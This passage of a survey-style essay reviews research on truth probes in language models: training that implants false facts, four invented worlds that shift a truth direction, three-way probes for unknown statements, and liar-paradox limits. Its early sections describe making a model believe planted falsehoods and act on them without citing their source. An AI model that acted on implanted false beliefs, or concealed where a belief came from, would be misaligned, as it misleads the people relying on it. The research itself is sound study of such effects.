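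But even when a probe successfully detects an implanted fact, this does not show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the stricter probe's output seemed to depend partly on how normal a statement was. The probe might have detected a trace of the documents' style rather than a judgement that the claim was false.

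Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make putting a false fact in the prompt work like training a model on documents about it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a special section of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that section. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on the new facts without mentioning the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model.

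The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. When the original model processed an answer based on a false fact in the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more strongly than usual. After the training, they appeared no more strongly than for true facts. The original model therefore registered the falsehood even though the prompt presented it as true, so this signal does not simply follow the prompt.

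However, all the documents presented their facts as true, so the change after training may simply mean that the model learned to suppress words like "false" whenever the special section appears. The model also changed its answers under repeated challenges more often than models trained separately on a single fact.

### Four invented worlds

The most direct way to test whether the signal follows the training text is to train copies of one model on incompatible accounts of the same subject. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson did this in *Social Priors* (2026) with accounts of why people use AI assistants. They invented four worlds that differ in what most users want: to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate interests, or simply to finish a task. They wrote matching sets of documents about the same 1,625 situations and trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on 12,358 documents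 from each world.

They fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations along with their negations, and applied it unchanged to all the trained copies. In each copy, claims from its own world scored as more true than claims from the other three. Negating the claims changed the scores accordingly, so the scores did not just reflect familiar subject matter.

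At most one of the four motives can be users' main one, so the signal favoured a false account in at least three of the four copies. The researchers trained the copies in the same way on documents with the same tasks and settings, so the difference probably comes from the content of the documents. They also derived the truth direction from data about cities and vocabulary, which included nothing about AI users. This is strong evidence that a general truth signal can follow the training text even when the text is wrong.

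The training affected the copies' decisions too. In one game, the model starts with $10 and can send part of it to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. After reading that a person had returned little in ten earlier games, the copies from the exploitative world sent that person an average of 8 cents. When a random device with the same record decided how much to return, they sent $7.19. The documents apparently made them distrust people in particular.

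Kumar and colleagues did not steer the truth direction, so these decisions might depend on something else that the documents changed. When the copies from the exploitative world had no record of earlier games, they sent people more money than the original model did, even though they expressed less trust in people.

The documents may also have turned each copy into a different speaker, such as a cynical one, with the signal following that speaker. The researchers tested a related idea by limiting how far the activations moved from the model's usual assistant character. The differences in stated beliefs and trust remained largely the same. They also applied the probe to plain statements with no character in the prompt, so a change in what the model had learned is a more likely explanation than role-play.

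These experiments show the signal following false text, but none shows it following the world when all the relevant text is wrong. Models trained only on old text could help test this. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. Nobody seems to have published a study of truth probes in them. If the signal follows the training text, popular errors of the period should score as true without any role-play. An error that scored as false would be especially interesting if measurements from the period contradicted it but no author had yet noticed.

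## Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe that can only label statements true or false has to give one of those labels to "The town of Brennoval is in Norway", although there is no such town. Its outputs on such statements can show what it responds to besides truth. For example, a probe that partly detects familiar claims might label every statement about an unknown town as false.

### A probe with three verdicts

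In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions behind most truth probes:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction, so less support for a statement always means more support for its negation.
- The answer key matches what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for rejecting it.
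- The signal is at the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", there is nothing to assess before "Latvia", yet ordinary probes often give confident verdicts at earlier words such as "city".

They count a statement s as true for a model if the model's knowledge K gives it enough support, and as false if K gives its negation enough support. The remaining statements are neither:

P(s | K) < ζ and P(not s | K) < ξ

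where ζ and ξ are the two thresholds. "Neither" therefore means a gap in the model's knowledge, and the statement may still have a truth value. The claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars would presumably count as neither, although it must be either true or false.

The researchers created such statements by generating names with letter patterns like those of real names, then removing any they found in databases or online. Examples include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

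Their probe combines three classifiers, which separate true statements, false statements and neither statements from everything else. Each classifier uses the activations of all the tokens in a statement. During training, it finds the tokens that best indicate its category and learns to separate them from all other tokens. A formula then converts the three rescaled scores z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

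A final step, conformal prediction, uses additional labelled statements to produce a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. If the set is empty or contains several labels, the probe does not classify the statement.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also added conformal prediction to the two-way probes, and counted a statement as neither when a probe did not classify it as true or false. The two-way probes still confidently classified many statements with invented names as true or false. In Llama-3-8B, they did this for most statements about invented cities.

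The three-way probe did much better. The table gives its average scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

| Training statements | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word definitions | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The probe clearly transfers between subjects. But its "neither" classifier may simply detect unfamiliar names, because all the "neither" statements contain invented names and none of the others do. The researchers acknowledge that statements with invented names may not represent other kinds of unknown or ambiguous statements. The claim about the stars would be a harder test, since all its words are familiar.

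### Whether truth and falsehood are opposites

The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, since their cosine was not −1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. However, the way they trained the classifiers could produce this result even if the model represented the two symmetrically.

Suppose that true statements have the activation (1, 0), false statements have the opposite activation, (−1, 0), and statements that are neither have (0, 2). Each group's direction is its activation minus the average of the other two. The direction for "true" is (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1), and the direction for "false" is (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (−1.5, −1). Their cosine is about −0.38, because both directions also point away from the statements that are neither. Without the third group, the two directions would be exact opposites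 by construction. The angle therefore depends partly on which other statements are in the training data.

In the steering experiments, the researchers added or subtracted each direction just before the model produced an answer, and compared the effect on the correct answer with the effect on a random one. On their standardised scale, the three-way probe's "true" direction had an effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the difference of averages. The two-way classifier of Bürger and colleagues scored 0.41, so a direction can influence answers about as strongly even if it does not handle statements that are neither true nor false well.

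### Familiar fiction and invented names

Researchers can use well-known fiction to separate familiarity from truth. Neither Staakess nor Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in a popular cartoon, is real, but Bikini Bottom has probably appeared many times in a model's training data. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses statements about well-known fiction and statements about unfamiliar inventions like Staakess to test how much a truth probe depends on familiarity.

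They measured familiarity by the average probability a model gave to the tokens that name the things in a statement. True and false statements generally scored highest, fictional ones came next, and those with invented names scored lowest in nearly every model.

The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true and retrained the probe. The activations stayed the same, so any change in the probe's classifications came from the new labels. They call it a retraction when the probe classified a true statement as true before the relabelling but not afterwards.

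As a toy example, suppose that the first number in an activation, x, measures support for a claim and the second, y, measures familiarity. The original probe accepts a statement if x is above 0.2. After relabelling, the probe accepts a statement if 2x − y is above 0.

| Statement | Activation | Original verdict | Verdict after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-supported truth | (1, 1) | True | True (score 1) |
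| Weakly supported truth | (0.3, 1) | True | Not true (score −0.4) |
| Falsehood | (−1, 1) | Not true | Not true (score −3) |
| Claim with an invented name | (0, −1) | Not true | True (score 1) |

To include the invented name, the new probe has to favour unfamiliar claims, and it therefore rejects a familiar truth with weaker support.

In the first version of the paper, which covered 16 models, relabelling the invented statements changed 40.6% of the probes' verdicts on word definitions, while relabelling the fictional ones changed fewer than 10%. The current version covers 21 models and reports much smaller effects. Typical retraction rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions, whichever statements the researchers relabelled. Relabelling invented statements still often caused more retractions than relabelling fictional ones for medicines and word definitions,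 but not for cities. The early figure of 40.6% is therefore poor evidence that truth directions are generally fragile.

The effect was much larger when Dies and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the probe. They listed statements from the widened "true" category in the prompt and asked the models to judge other statements. When the list contained invented names, the models no longer accepted 51% to 53% of the true statements about cities that they had accepted without the list. With fictional places, the figure was only 17% to 27%. The results changed little whether the invented names imitated the letter patterns of real names or fictional ones, so spelling probably does not explain the gap.

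Fictional and invented places had different effects even though neither exists, which suggests that these tests measure familiarity as well as real-world truth. A model can recognise Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon and keep it separate from real geography, but it has no context for placing claims about Norminsk, an invented city.

The arrangement of the activations offers a more specific explanation for the probe results. The first version of the paper measured each group's distance from the true statements, averaged over the models.

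| Group | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Statements with invented names | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Fictional statements | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

Fictional statements form a distant group, so relabelling them often doesn't change how a probe classifies statements about real places. Statements with invented names are close to the boundary between true and false, so relabelling them disrupts the probe more. But fiction also differs from factual text in style and vocabulary, so familiarity may not fully explain the distance.

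### Holding a belief alongside others

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a later paper by the same research group published in September 2026, introduces a measure that requires no relabelling. It tests whether a model's belief remains supported when considered together with other claims the model accepts or leaves open. For example, a model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable than its belief about Paris.

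The researchers used the three-way probe to divide statements into beliefs, disbeliefs and suspended beliefs, which are those the probe classifies as neither. For a belief P, the stability score is

γ(P) = share of the other statements x, believed or suspended, for which P(P | x) > t

A probe applied to sentences of the form "Given x, P" estimates the probability of P given x. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classified as beliefs. If a belief's probability stays above t given 8 of 10 other statements, its stability is 0.8.

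Across 12 models, the median of the average scores was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. The differences could reflect how often people write about each subject, but questions about cities also have clearer answers than questions about word definitions. A low score may also have little to do with the belief itself. Most pairs of statements about cities are unrelated, so a consistent reasoner should rarely change its mind about one when given the other. Some of the instability may come from the probe working poorly on unusual sentences. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked the beliefs similarly but put most scores close to 1, so the ranking is more informative than the scores themselves.

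The researchers then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability and had a user repeatedly challenge them. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in the less stable beliefs changed more on average, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 of the 36. The measure may capture something about how models respond to pressure, but it does not indicate whether a belief is correct, because a misconception that the model keeps through every challenge would count as highly stable.

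### A sentence about the probe's own score

Some sentences are a problem for any truth probe, even when their words are familiar. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) gives this example: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe classifies it as true, and true if the probe classifies it as false, so the probe is wrong either way.

Jansma's argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018), a paper on quantum mechanics, summarises the theorem, which applies to formal languages that can express basic arithmetic. The proof runs as follows:

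1. Suppose a language has a predicate True such that, for every sentence φ, True("φ") holds exactly when φ does.
2. Arithmetic allows the language to describe its own sentences, by giving each one a number. Together with the word "not", this makes it possible to construct a sentence L that holds exactly when True("L") does not. In English, L would be "This sentence is not true", known as the liar.
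3. Applying the supposition to L, True("L") holds exactly when L does. But L holds exactly when True("L") does not.
4. So True("L") holds exactly when it does not. This is impossible, and the language cannot contain such a predicate.

Tarski avoided the contradiction by defining truth for a language only within a richer language, whose own sentences the definition does not cover.

Degrees of truth solve the problem only in part. If the liar has a truth value x between 0 and 1, its negation has the value 1 − x, and the two are equal when x = 0.5. But Jansma then considers "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". The correct score would be

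f(x) = 1 if x < 0.5, and f(x) = 0 otherwise

and no x satisfies f(x) = x. A third verdict does not help either. Consider "The three-way probe does not classify this sentence as true". If the probe classifies it as true, the probe is wrong. If it answers "false" or "neither", the sentence is true and the probe has missed it.

Jansma also tried the attack on a probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 new sentences, but its scores for sentences about its own output were erratic. It correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference does not always make a sentence difficult. The test shows little about the model, because the model was given no information about the probe's score. Jansma presents the test only as a small demonstration, and the theoretical argument does not depend on it.

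The argument rules out a probe that is right about every English sentence. But it applies to any probe that English can describe, whether or not the probe uses a direction, so it is not evidence against truth directions in particular. It also does not rule out a probe that is right about every sentence that does not mention the probe, such as sentences about cities.

This limit also does not show that models lack a concept of truth, because people face it too. Consider "Maria will never judge this sentence to be true". If she ever judges it true, it is false. If she never does, it is true, and she has missed a truth that others can recognize. Maria still has a concept of truth, and a model should not have to meet a standard that no person could. *Truth and the liar paradox* (2011) suggests that our intuitions about truth may have developed from unproblematic cases and may not hold for self-referential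 sentences. It concludes that no predicate can have all the properties we expect of truth.

### Circular claims that have an answer

It is more reasonable to ask how models handle difficult sentences that do have an answer. Two experiments suggest that smaller models too often call such sentences paradoxical.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 sentences as coherent, contradictory (such as "The object is entirely red and not red"), paradoxical (such as "This sentence is false") or underdetermined. The model called 58 of them paradoxical, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. A probe separated coherent sentences from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.5 and classifiers given only the text reached at most 0.52. This could be another signal for statements that are not straightforwardly true or false, but Lee did not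 test statements with invented names, so it may be unrelated to the three-way probe's "neither" signal.

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested claims about truth more directly, with puzzles like this one:

- A says that B's statement is true.
- B says that C's statement is false.
- C says that A's statement is false and B's is true.

A's statement has the same truth value as B's, so C is wrong, which makes B right and therefore A right too. This is the only solution, but nobody can find it by settling one statement at a time, because each depends on another. The philosopher Saul Kripke called such statements ungrounded. The liar sentence is also ungrounded but has no solution, while "This sentence is true" has two, because it can consistently be either true or false.

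Bae used 56 circular puzzles, each with exactly one solution, and wrote two comparison versions of each. One kept the same answers but replaced some references with fixed values, which removed the circularity. The other expressed the same conditions as logical formulas that did not mention truth. Four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters had to decide whether a particular statement was true, false, undetermined or part of an inconsistent set. Bae also took a reading along a truth direction, fitted to sums, at the end of each question.

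| Version | Correct answers | Wrongly called inconsistent, compared with circular version | AUROC of truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | – | 0.44–0.51 |
| Circles removed | 72% | 31.0 points less often | 0.69–0.85 |
| Logical formulas | 18% | 36.4 points less often | 0.52–0.60 |

The formulas were the hardest version, yet the models rarely labeled them inconsistent, so difficulty alone does not explain the false paradoxes. Neither does the truth direction, because its accuracy was also close to chance on the formulas. Without the circles, the direction worked well only when the model could reach the answer in one step. This fits the earlier results on counting and arithmetic, where probes did poorly on answers the model had not yet worked out.

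These errors seem to come from a difficulty with circular dependence in general, not with the word "true". Bae also rewrote the puzzles with registers that are on or off instead of statements that are true or false. Circles increased the rate of false paradoxes by 32.1 points in this version and by 29.9 points in the version about truth. So although a model that understands truth should be able to reason from claims such as "What B said is true", these errors don't seem to be good evidence that it lacks the concept.
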